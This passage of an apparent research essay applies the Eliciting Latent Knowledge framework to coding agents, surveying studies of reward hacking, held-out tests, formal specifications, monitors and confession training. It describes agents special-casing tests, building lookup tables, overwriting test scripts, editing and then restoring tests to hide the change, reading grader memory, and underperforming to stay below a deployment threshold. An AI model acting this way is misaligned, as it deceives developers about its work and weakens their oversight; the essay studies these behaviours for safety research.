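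A submission that passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one looks like a hack, but the strict evaluator can also fail a program for unrelated reasons. Finding one of the three mechanisms in the code isn't conclusive either, because the suspicious line may never run, or the program may be correct without it. Hu and colleagues therefore require all three pieces of evidence. For a submission *s* with test cases *C*, their criterion is:

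RH(*s*, *C*) = 1 if and only if D(*s*) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(*s*, *C*) = 1 and E_strict(*s*, *C*) = 0

Here RH = 1 means a confirmed reward hack, D(*s*) is the set of known mechanisms found in the code, and each E is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The researchers trained four open models on hard contest problems and rewarded them for passing the leaky evaluator. When the instructions described the three hacks, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose during training while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Someone who saw only the leaky results would have concluded that the models were learning to solve hard problems. Forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them.

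The researchers then showed other models code from agents that had learned to hack. After seeing ten passing submissions from one of these agents, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in about 85% of its own submissions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

Hu and colleagues inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label, so the criterion seems to produce few false positives. That inspection can't show how many hacks the criterion misses. It does miss some. Two of the trained models also learned to hardcode answers to the test cases, and those programs passed the strict evaluator because it uses the same inputs. In the thought experiment, such a program corresponds to a fake diamond filmed by a camera that nobody can tamper with.

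### Trying inputs the agent hasn't seen

Special-casing depends on knowing the test inputs, so held-out tests are the natural defence. In Gabor and colleagues' study of short contest problems, held-out tests added little once a model had read the code. They probably matter more when a program is too long to read.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined features that the written description already required to work together. In one run, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. The agent put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked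 up each test program's answer in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure selected the table over this compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests, just as the vault's search selects the plan with the best-looking video.

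Most failures on the held-out tests were less deliberate. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its features worked separately but failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates, although they say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in this case. The gap actually measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality. That is enough for a customer who wants a working database, but it doesn't show that the agent had any hidden knowledge to elicit.

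Larger gaps tended to occur on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts only roughly where visible tests will mislead.

Held-out tests are also finite, though a developer can extend them by generating random inputs. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction *p* of the inputs that the developer draws from. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, 500 random inputs will miss the fault less than 1% of the time. If the program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time. A program hard-coded for only three lists would fail almost immediately, but a fault that appears only on one particular date could go undetected through years of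 random testing.

### Comparing with a trusted program

Random inputs are useful only if the developer can tell which outputs are right. The developer can check them by running the same inputs through a trusted reference program. Such a program exists when the task is to speed up an existing routine, but usually not when the software is new. The two programs also have to run separately, or the new one may fetch the reference program's answer, as o3's code did from METR's grader.

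A difference between the two programs doesn't prove that the new one is wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites PatchDiff, an earlier tool that compared agents' repairs with the original programmers'. When people reviewed repairs that differed, they could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect. A task often leaves details open, such as the wording of an error message, and an honest agent may choose differently from the original programmer.

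Yao and colleagues try to avoid penalising such choices. A language model reads an agent's solution and writes new tests for requirements that the solution may violate. The system keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second model rejects tests for anything the task does not require. The system found violations in 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of repair tasks, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tests to avoid this weakness.

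Most of these failures could be oversights, since an agent can miss a requirement. One that looks deliberate involved compressed data. The official test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another, so the agent's program cut off the end of the first, which made it invalid. A test that tried to decompress the file would have exposed this.

The final judgment still depends on a model's reading of the task, and tests that are fair to one solution can be unfair to another. To save money, Yao and colleagues also tried reusing tests written for one solution on every other solution to the same task. Only about half of the solutions rejected this way had also failed the individual audit. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions, so some of the rejected solutions may have been reasonable.

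### Proof against a written specification

Formal verification goes further than any set of examples. The developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and software checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. No such proof is available for the vault, because it would need an exact description of the room and the burglar in it, which nobody has. A program's text comes close to being an exact description of the program.

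*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a checker "sound" if every program it accepts is correct. Test suites are unsound because a wrong program can pass them. A formal verifier is sound relative to the specification, provided that the checking software and whatever it relies on work correctly. It can still fail to verify a correct program, often until someone adds hints to the proof.

The specification is the weak point. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be sorted, and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the original list and occurred once in the result. A model wrote a useless program that returned an empty list, with a valid proof that it met the specification. An empty list counts as sorted, and no number is in it or occurs once in it, so both sides of the second requirement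 are always false and therefore agree.

Training can push a model towards such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model rewarded by a formal verifier soon began to produce short, repetitive outputs. The verifier correctly accepted some of these because they satisfied the specification, even though they didn't solve the intended task. The paper calls this "specification hacking".

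Asking another model to write the specification introduces further mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but a model required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allowed 3 and 6. Another specification was so strict that it rejected correct solutions. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a model that reads the program while writing the specification may copy the program's error into it, so that the wrong program passes. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore still has to read the specification, though it may be easier to read than the program.

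### The case that no coding reward is fully reliable

*The Verification Horizon* argues that these problems have no final solution, because no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve. Tests, scoring guides and model judges all stand in for what people want, and people often can't say what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. Training worsens the mismatch between the reward and what people want, because it also strengthens behaviour that exploits that mismatch.

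Under the paper's criteria, a check should be practical at scale, reflect what the user wants, and resist gaming. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and can consider more of it, but a stronger agent may learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers understand what the user wants and are hard to game, but there aren't enough of them. Tests can also fail good work, and the researchers found some that expected a typo in the output.

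The paper cites Rice's theorem as independent support. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove that a particular sorting program works. The argument from training is more relevant to coding agents.

The paper's own experiment supports that argument. The researchers trained a model on repair tasks with a monitor that flagged shortcuts such as copying the original repair from the internet, which rerunning the tests can't detect. When the model was trained without the monitor, 28.57% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but were flagged, compared with 0.56% when it was trained with the monitor. Passes that weren't flagged rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the researchers used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the results,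 so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts the monitor missed, although they kept reviewing new attempts and updating it with the shortcuts they found.

Coding resembles the vault more closely when a program has a definite fault that the available checks don't reveal than when it is unclear what the user wants. That uncertainty is a real problem for software, but the owner of the diamond knows exactly what to ask.

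### Are more tests like more cameras?

Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on extra cameras, because a sophisticated plan might defeat them all and because people adding sensors could end up competing with their own AI.

The worry about sophisticated plans is weaker for tests. A camera has to operate while the AI is still acting, but a developer can invent a test after the agent has finished and run it on a machine the agent can't reach. The program can then respond only in ways the agent built into it beforehand. The worry doesn't disappear, because a program could behave well whenever it detects a test, or fail only on an input that nobody tries. Some software also takes actions that no one can undo, such as sending money or controlling machinery. Developers can rehearse these in a simulation, but the real action happens only once, as it does in the vault.

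Christiano and colleagues want to avoid a contest in which powerful AI systems search for plans to fool people and withhold important information. Ordinary testing isn't such a contest, because an honest programmer's mistakes don't adapt to the tests, but training an agent against tests comes much closer. *The Verification Horizon* accepts the contest as permanent when it recommends that checks evolve along with the agents.

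More tests don't reliably solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and held-out results fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Keeping tests secret helps only until developers use the results to choose or reward agents. Training then favours whatever passes the secret tests, even though the agent never reads them.

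For now, when an agent gets a faulty program past these checks, the developer usually just ends up with a bad program, which is less serious than the disasters that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. But their concern that an AI may withhold what it knows already applies to code. An agent may know which input breaks its program while the developer has to search through millions. If the agent named that input, the developer could confirm the fault with a single run.

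## Does it matter that a coding agent is one policy without a separate reporter?

A coding agent can name an input that breaks its program only if it knows of one. Christiano and colleagues can say that the vault's AI knows about the tampering because its predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the false camera image.

A coding agent is a policy, and training only pushes it towards actions that earn reward, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that learn to predict how their surroundings respond from systems that learn how to act without explicitly modelling those responses. The vault system in the thought experiment relies on prediction, but a coding agent might earn its reward without it. It could then hack its tests without knowing that its program is wrong, and there would be no hidden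 knowledge to elicit.

### Hacking by habit

Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to overwrite the script that runs the tests with one that always reports success. It gets the reward, so reinforcement learning makes the same action more likely next time. After thousands of tasks, the agent may overwrite the script every time out of habit. It never needs to work out whether its code works, because the reward is the same either way.

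A model can also earn reward for a wrong program without trying to cheat, in which case it has no cheating to report. In the training experiments of EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty attempts that passed a weak checker because its tests covered too little.

The argument about the predictor isn't conclusive either. Christiano and colleagues accept that a realistic predictor might use simple heuristics or correlations. If a certain command had always come before a picture of the diamond, the predictor could forecast the picture from the command alone. Such shortcuts work for familiar tricks, but Christiano and colleagues worry about plans that are new and elaborate. The same distinction applies to coding agents. An agent could repeat a stock trick out of habit. But when METR asked o3 to write a fast numerical routine for a graphics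 processor, it searched the grader's memory for the answer, which habit doesn't explain well.

Habit may also explain less reward hacking than it used to. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, systems used to find reward hacks mostly by accident, through random exploration, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated. In *BAITBENCH*, the agent named the shortcut in writing or questioned its validity in 59% of 681 hacked runs. Its awareness is less clear in the other 41%.

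### What a capable policy has to know

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that a capable agent can act from habit alone. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ, meaning its chance of reaching each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

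Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider could calculate an estimate of it, *P̂*, from the agent's choices alone. The outsider would offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursued, since a competent agent goes for the one it is more likely to reach. For *n* greater than 1, the error is limited by:

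|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent performs as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, and a result follows half the time, the estimate of that probability from the agent's choices can be off by at most 0.1. For a result that follows 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the result can happen at all. If an agent is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action, we can't learn anything useful about these probabilities from its choices.

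An agent that can repair unfamiliar software over dozens of steps has therefore probably learned a lot about what its commands do, for instance that rewriting an expected answer turns a failed test into a pass. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. A coding agent often can't, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a version without that assumption.

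The result is still weaker than what the vault argument provides. An agent may understand exactly how its edits affect the tests and never consider what its program does with 8, 5, 7, because the reward doesn't depend on that. Even if an outsider could recover some information by setting the agent many different goals, the agent may not use that information while it works on one of them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides more convincing evidence, from inside a policy. It studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, through reinforcement learning and without a separate model of the game. The researchers found internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's moves, and altering those plans changed its behaviour. So a policy can acquire the kind of knowledge that the vault's predictor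 has, at least in a small puzzle.

Coding agents also start as language models, which learn to predict text, including code and its documentation, before anyone rewards them for passing tests. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may already know how ending a process or configuring a testing tool affects the result, and that reinforcement learning can draw reward hacks out of this knowledge. But a model could know how a hack works without noticing that its program for a particular task is wrong.

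### Applying the criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. They don't claim that any of the features is necessary, and they offer no formal definition of knowledge. The table applies the features to the question "Does this program sort lists that aren't in the tests?"

| Feature | The vault's predictor | A coding agent |
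|---|---|---|
| The question is clearly about a fact in the world | Yes | Yes, though "Is this a reward hack?" is less clear |
| The right and wrong answers are very different | Yes | Yes for a program that sorts nothing, less so for a heuristic that usually works |
| The fact has effects that people roughly understand | Yes | Yes, the program gives wrong output |
| The model understands people's words, and answers correctly where people can tell | Assumed | Likely, since it is a language model |
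| The fact matters to the model's success in training | Yes, it changes the video | Only if it affects the tests |
| Something in the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its score | Yes, if the forecast relies on it | Unknown without looking inside |
| The model did better in this particular case because it tracked the fact | Yes | Depends on the hack |

Up to the point where the table covers training, code is at least as good a subject for ELK as the diamond. From there on, the answer depends on how the agent hacked. Suppose an agent asked to sort lists has written a program that returns every list unchanged, and its tests are failing. It might change a test to expect 2, 1 as the output for 2, 1. The program passes the altered test only because it is wrong, since a program that sorted the list would fail. An agent that regularly changes tests to match its program's errors must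 be registering those errors somehow.

If the agent instead replaces the script with one that always reports success, the agent passes whatever its program does, so passing isn't evidence that it noticed the fault. Both hacks tamper with the test and correspond to tampering with the camera, but only the altered test gives much reason to think the agent knows about the fault. The models in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* that sometimes overwrote their test function when their program was correct look more like the agent that replaces the script.

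The last feature in the table doesn't fit special-casing well. It involves imagining that the fact had been different while the model's output stayed the same. But the fault in a special-cased program is part of the output, and the same text could never have been a working sorting program. In practice, the log can provide better evidence. If it shows that the agent ran its program on a fourth list, got a wrong answer and then added rules for the three lists in the tests, the agent clearly had the information.

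### The problem without the predictor

Christiano and colleagues state the ELK problem for any trainable model and any loss (the measure of error that training reduces), not only for machines built like the vault. One of their examples is reinforcement learning in which an agent acts in the real world before it receives a reward. The task is to modify the model so that it can answer a question in ordinary language after producing all its other outputs. The modified model must do its original job about as well as before, in about the same time, and need about as many resources to train. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

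A coding agent fits this description. It submits its program, and then a developer asks it whether the program works. It doesn't need a separate reporter, since even the vault's reporter is an extra output attached to the predictor's own computation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds in a footnote that the statement applies almost word for word to agents trained by reinforcement learning without a model of their environment, provided the agent has gained some knowledge that helps it do well in training. Another footnote describes a vault that uses a learned policy to guide its search, and adds that ELK would matter for that policy too.

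Their main worked example does depend on the predictor. In it, the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram in which each point stands for a fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire, and arrows show which facts affect which. The predictor fills in the actions and the video so far, then calculates how likely the other facts are, including what the camera will show next. The person has a different, smaller Bayes net. The direct translator converts facts from the predictor's net into the person's, while the human simulator works from the actions and the video using only the person's net.

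This example doesn't carry over as it stands, because a policy need not contain anything like the predictor's net. The human simulator carries over easily, because it needs only what a reviewer would see, which the diff and the test results supply. The direct translator is harder to carry over, because it needs a fact to translate, and an agent that hacks by habit may not have one.

Suppose such an agent says that its program works and has no idea that it doesn't. Under the general statement, the answer counts as a success because the agent didn't know a better one. Even a perfect solution to ELK would not reveal this hack, so developers would have to find it by testing or reading the code.

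Developers could also build the missing predictor by training a monitor to forecast whether a submitted program will pass its tests. If working programs and cheating programs pass for sufficiently different reasons, a monitor with near-perfect forecasts would have to distinguish between them. It would then be in the same position as the vault's predictor, because it would have been trained to forecast passes, not to report the hacks it can distinguish. Ambiguous hacks weaken the argument, because they make the two kinds of reason less distinct.

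### One hundred submissions

The main difficulty in training an honest reporter arises even without a predictor. In an invented example, an agent submits 100 programs, 20 of which are hacks. A grader catches 14 of the hacks, misses six and raises no false alarms. Developers want the agent to report its own hacks, so they train it to match the grader's verdicts.

Suppose the agent knows about all 20 hacks. If it reports them truthfully, it agrees with the grader on 94 of the 100 programs and disagrees on the six hacks that the grader missed. If it predicts the grader's verdicts instead, it agrees on all 100, so training favours predicting the verdicts over reporting truthfully.

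The obvious remedy is to train only on programs that the grader judged correctly, which are the 80 honest ones and the 14 hacks it caught. Now the two ways of answering score the same:

| Programs | Truthful report | Prediction of the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, compared with the grader | 94 match | 100 match |
| The 94 graded correctly, compared with the grader | 94 match | 94 match |
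| The six missed hacks, compared with the truth | 6 match | 0 match |

Carefully selecting the training examples removes the penalty for honesty but doesn't reward it, so which habit the agent learns depends on what its training method happens to favour. A single missed hack labelled "honest" in the training set is enough to break the tie, because the truthful agent then matches 94 of the 95 labels and the other matches all 95.

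Christiano and colleagues think developers could get errors of this kind under control, and they regard the tie as the deeper problem. They estimate that if training an honest reporter took only 10,000 examples, developers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and training a second model to point out how a label might be mistaken. In the example of the 100 programs, the second model would have to flag the labels on all six missed hacks as possibly wrong.

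If the agent is unaware of three of the six hacks that the grader missed, it sincerely calls those three honest, as the grader does, and its agreement with the grader rises from 94 to 97. So when the training set includes the grader's mistakes, an agent can improve its score by knowing less about its own code, without lying.

### When the same model acts and answers

In the vault, the predictor doesn't choose the plan, so an owner could train a reporter without changing what the predictor forecasts. A coding agent uses the same parameters to edit the files and to answer questions about them. Suppose developers withhold the reward whenever the agent admits to a hack. It can still get the reward by writing a program that works, or by hacking and denying it. If the task is too hard for it, only hacking and denying it will get the reward. The agent may also benefit from not checking its work,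 because it has less to admit if it never tries its program on a fourth list. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalising models for disclosing hacks led them to hide what they were doing.

Developers can avoid some of this by training the agent for its job first and only afterwards teaching it to answer questions, which the general statement of ELK allows. They could teach a copy and leave the original unchanged. But if they then use the copy's answers to reward the original in another round of training, the original will learn whatever behavior the copy fails to report, as it would with any other monitor.

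Asking an agent about its own conduct is also difficult because a question such as "Does this code contain a reward hack?" can become a question about purpose. Christiano and colleagues want questions about the outside world, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and avoid asking what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Two agents might submit the same faulty program, one because it overlooked a case and the other because it realised that the tests wouldn't cover that case. A question about the program has the same answer for both, which is enough for someone who needs working software, but someone deciding what behaviour to reward may want to tell the two agents apart.

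A model may also recognise reward hacks in general but misdescribe its own. Hu and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after training had led it to hack its tests. It identified the techniques as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking. One small model is limited evidence, but the result is a reason to ask "Does this file make failed tests count as passes?" before asking "Did you cheat?"

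An agent that planned a hack has an advantage over a reviewer because it already knows what the suspicious line is for, while the reviewer has to work it out. Christiano and colleagues note a similar advantage when they consider letting a trusted person operate the vault. The operator understands the plan better than an observer could, having chosen each action for its effect. The agent lacks this advantage if it acted from habit.

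Language seems to make the coding case easier as well. Unlike a predictor that tracks points in space, a coding agent already uses words such as "test" and "wrong", and people invented most of the concepts in a program, so an honest answer should be easier to put into words. But the model also learned from the same training text what reviewers tend to say about code, which makes the human simulator easier to learn too. Christiano and colleagues consider whether a reporter might reuse what the predictor has learned about people, and are sceptical that this would help with ELK. In 2021 they were already concerned that, as language models improved, it would become harder to tell whether a model was explaining its beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

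### Agents that plan

Christiano and colleagues have a separate worry about learned optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search or learn. They describe a model that compares plans using a smaller model of the world inside it, picks the plan it expects to score best, and has a scratchpad for its intermediate work. This was speculative when they wrote it, but today's coding agents look rather similar, since they write out their reasoning, try several approaches and keep what works.

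If a coding agent plans, much of the argument that the AI must know about the tampering applies again. An agent that rewrites a test because it expects its repair to fail has compared the consequences of two actions, as the vault's search does using the predictor. But an agent that works out how to score well on tests may also work out which answers will score well when a developer questions it. Christiano and colleagues think that a sufficiently powerful model of this kind would probably know whether a given case could have appeared in its training. It might then answer truthfully where people could have checked and quite differently elsewhere. More deliberate hacking therefore makes it safer to assume that the agent knows about the tampering, but it also makes the agent's record on checkable questions weaker evidence about its other answers.

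Their other case is a model that trains a further model as part of its work, which coding agents now do routinely. Suppose an agent builds a fraud detector by training a small neural network, and the network scores well because fraudulent accounts in the test data happen to have numbers in an unusual format. The agent may not know this and may honestly report that the detector works. The information that the network relies on the number format is inside the network, so developers would have to elicit it from there.

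A reporter that had to answer questions about such a network might learn to train a second reporter inside itself, and the easiest one to train might again be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggested finding the inner network so that people can question it directly, or asking the model for evidence that its answer came from an honest method, but they hadn't worked out either idea. They didn't know whether translating between the AI's concepts and people's made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%, and they thought their best practical methods would almost certainly fail for large enough models that optimise in this way.

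A developer can read part of a coding agent's scratchpad, in the form of files and written reasoning. The vault's owner had no comparable record of the predictor's calculations. Being able to read the scratchpad helps only to the extent that the agent writes down what it is actually doing.

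## Does the agent know that it cheated, and does it say so when asked?

The easiest way to learn what a coding agent knows about its program is to ask it. Current agents often answer frankly. If an agent says "I wrote the three test lists into the program", the developer doesn't have to search the code to find out how it passed the tests.

A model may represent somewhere in its computation that its solution is a hack and never mention it, or it may admit the hack when asked. It may also admit the hacks that reviewers can see and deny the ones they would miss. To test the comparison with the vault in ELK, we need to ask about hacks that reviewers would miss, because a human simulator would also admit to any hack they could find.

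### What o3 said about its own plans

o3 disowned one of its hacking plans all ten times that METR asked about it. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

METR also ran o3 on one task 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with an added sentence asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes some of the results. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% with the added sentence. The difference is only three runs, so it doesn't show that the sentence increased hacking, but the sentence didn't reduce hacking in these runs. Not knowing what the user wanted is therefore a poor explanation for these hacks.

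An agent can also be wrong about its own cheating. In another task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to the problems, wrongly assuming that they were available. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. If a developer asked such an agent whether it had used the answers, it could sincerely but wrongly say that it had.

o3's candour doesn't show that it would reveal anything hidden. It had written its plan out, so any competent reader of the conversation could have given the same answer. METR had also found the hacks before it asked about them, by checking suspiciously high scores or having another model read the output, and then reviewing the runs by hand. When it compared these two search methods on an older model, each one missed hacks that the other found. METR couldn't ask about hacks that both had missed.

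### Silent until asked

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the short programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, where an agent can pass an altered task only by cheating. The agents worked in sealed containers. Software outside the containers logged and signed every command, so any later change to the log would be detectable, and Ghosh reran the tests on a copy of the finished files.

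In the main study, the models cheated 55 times, always by special-casing. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know.

| Model | Cheats | Mentioned the special case before anyone asked | Mentioned it in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

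The silence needn't mean the agents were hiding anything, because Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked, and the log doesn't include their private reasoning. The request for a report also invited the agents to disclose what they had done. Ghosh notes that an agent might say less in a report nobody asked for, or in one for a reader it wanted to please.

A model judge found all 55 cheats, whether it read the full log or only the final report. Fixed rules that searched the log for signs such as edited tests or copied test values found 27. The rules missed special cases that contained no copied value, such as returning 0 whenever a certain input is 0. The agents admitted to those too, so asking them revealed more than the rules did. But the judge missed no cheats, so *Truthgate* contains no case where asking the agent revealed one that the judge had missed.

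In three runs, Sonnet edited the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original in its next step, so the final files don't show the edit. An agent could write an honest-looking report that admits to the special case in its program but leaves out the edit, and only the log would reveal it.

Ghosh also found evidence of what Sonnet knew in how it responded to instructions. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with the basic instructions, but on only one when Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." It could hardly have followed that instruction without recognising when it was about to special-case a test. It cheated on between six and eight tasks when told that the session was recorded, or that a person or an AI would review its work. Since o3 ignored similar instructions on METR's task, an agent may recognise a hack and go ahead anyway.

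In a further experiment, Ghosh gave Sonnet a tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks but never used that tool to write the cheat, so it showed no sign of moving its cheating out of view. In five of 40 separate runs, it reported that the tests passed before it had run them. The tests then failed, and it corrected all five reports. An agent can therefore make a false claim because it hasn't checked, rather than because it is concealing what it knows.

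### Reporting a faulty test

Agents also notice problems with the tests without mentioning them. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models the nine EvilGenie problems that have faulty tests. In some runs, the agent had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. In others, it had a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers, or both the channel and the policy. Each condition had 360 runs.

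| What Gomez added | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Escalation channel and written policy | 5.3% |

With both additions, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and only two Gemini models continued. The channel came with instructions that escalating was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the effect may come from that advice rather than from the channel itself.

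Gomez also used GPT-4o to look for signs that an agent had noticed a problem with the tests. It found them in the agent's visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs (44.3%), but in the submitted answer in only 213 (11.8%). The agent could have mentioned the problem in its answer in any run without a special tool.

When agents did use the channel, they named the real fault in 153 of their 154 reports. In the 720 runs where the channel was available, GPT-4o identified the fault from the agent's reasoning and comments in 275, and the agents reported it in 73 more. In those 73 runs, the agent volunteered a real fault that GPT-4o had missed, which comes closer to ELK than METR's or Ghosh's results do.

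The comparison is limited, however, because the agents reported faults in the tests, not their own conduct, and they hacked in only two of the 154 runs in which they escalated. An agent has nothing to lose by saying that a test is wrong, but it might lose its reward by admitting that it exploited the test. Gomez also knew the faults in all nine problems beforehand and could check each report against a list, whereas the owner of the vault has no such list.

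### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove the penalty for admitting a hack. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user and then, on request, produces a second output called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that hacks its tests therefore keeps the reward for passing them and can earn more by explaining how it cheated.

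OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that the model didn't confess to is higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess to 22% of its violations. The eWeek trade-press article *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives a more direct figure for some of the hacking tests, in which the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations.

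OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If so, most of them don't count as failures of ELK, since an honest model can't report what it doesn't know. But OpenAI could examine only the violations that its evaluation detected, and would have counted any that the model successfully concealed from the evaluation as good behaviour.

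In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who helped develop the method, later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, where before it might have said only that it was unsure.

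In one test, however, training seemed to make the model less likely to confess fully by the judge's standard. The model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Most of its failures to confess fully after training were borderline cases in which it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A similar confession about software would be enough to stop a developer from using a bad program, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had cheated.

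### Can a confession reveal more than its judge can see?

A judge model decides whether each confession earns a reward, so confession training seems to have the same weakness as training the vault's reporter. The training could teach the agent to confess only to what the judge would have noticed.

Barak and colleagues reply that telling the truth is easier. They imagine a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model gets more reward on average by hacking. But confessing is a separate and easier task. If a false denial would also fool the judge half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. The judge probably will, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the hack, and one line is much easier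 to check than a whole program.

Put more generally, their argument is that an agent gets more reward on average for an honest confession than for a false denial whenever the judge is more likely to accept the confession.

A confession judge also has the advantage of reading the agent's account before judging, so it can reward the agent for revealing a hack that the judge would not have found alone. The grader in the example of the 100 submissions gave its final verdicts before the agent said anything.

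OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a weaker judge, which was bad at counting and scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it did, and this often fooled the judge. As training continued, the judge became less accurate about the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures. A human simulator would have reported that the sentences had the right number of words, because it reports whatever the judge would conclude.

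This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to report failures its judge doesn't notice. But people can count the words in a sentence, and even the weak judge could easily confirm the failure once the confession pointed it out. A confession listing the commands that corrupted the computer's memory would be less useful to the vault's owner, because nobody understands the physics that the attack exploits.

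A reader commenting on a forum copy of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues doubts that the confession method will work for long. In the worrying ELK cases, the commenter argues, the AI answers as a human simulator would, either to deceive or because it learned to answer questions that way. It then reports in its confession that everything is fine, or presents a minor fault as the worst thing it did, and checking that claim is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter still expects confessions to expose flagrant hacks, and some subtler ones as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with.

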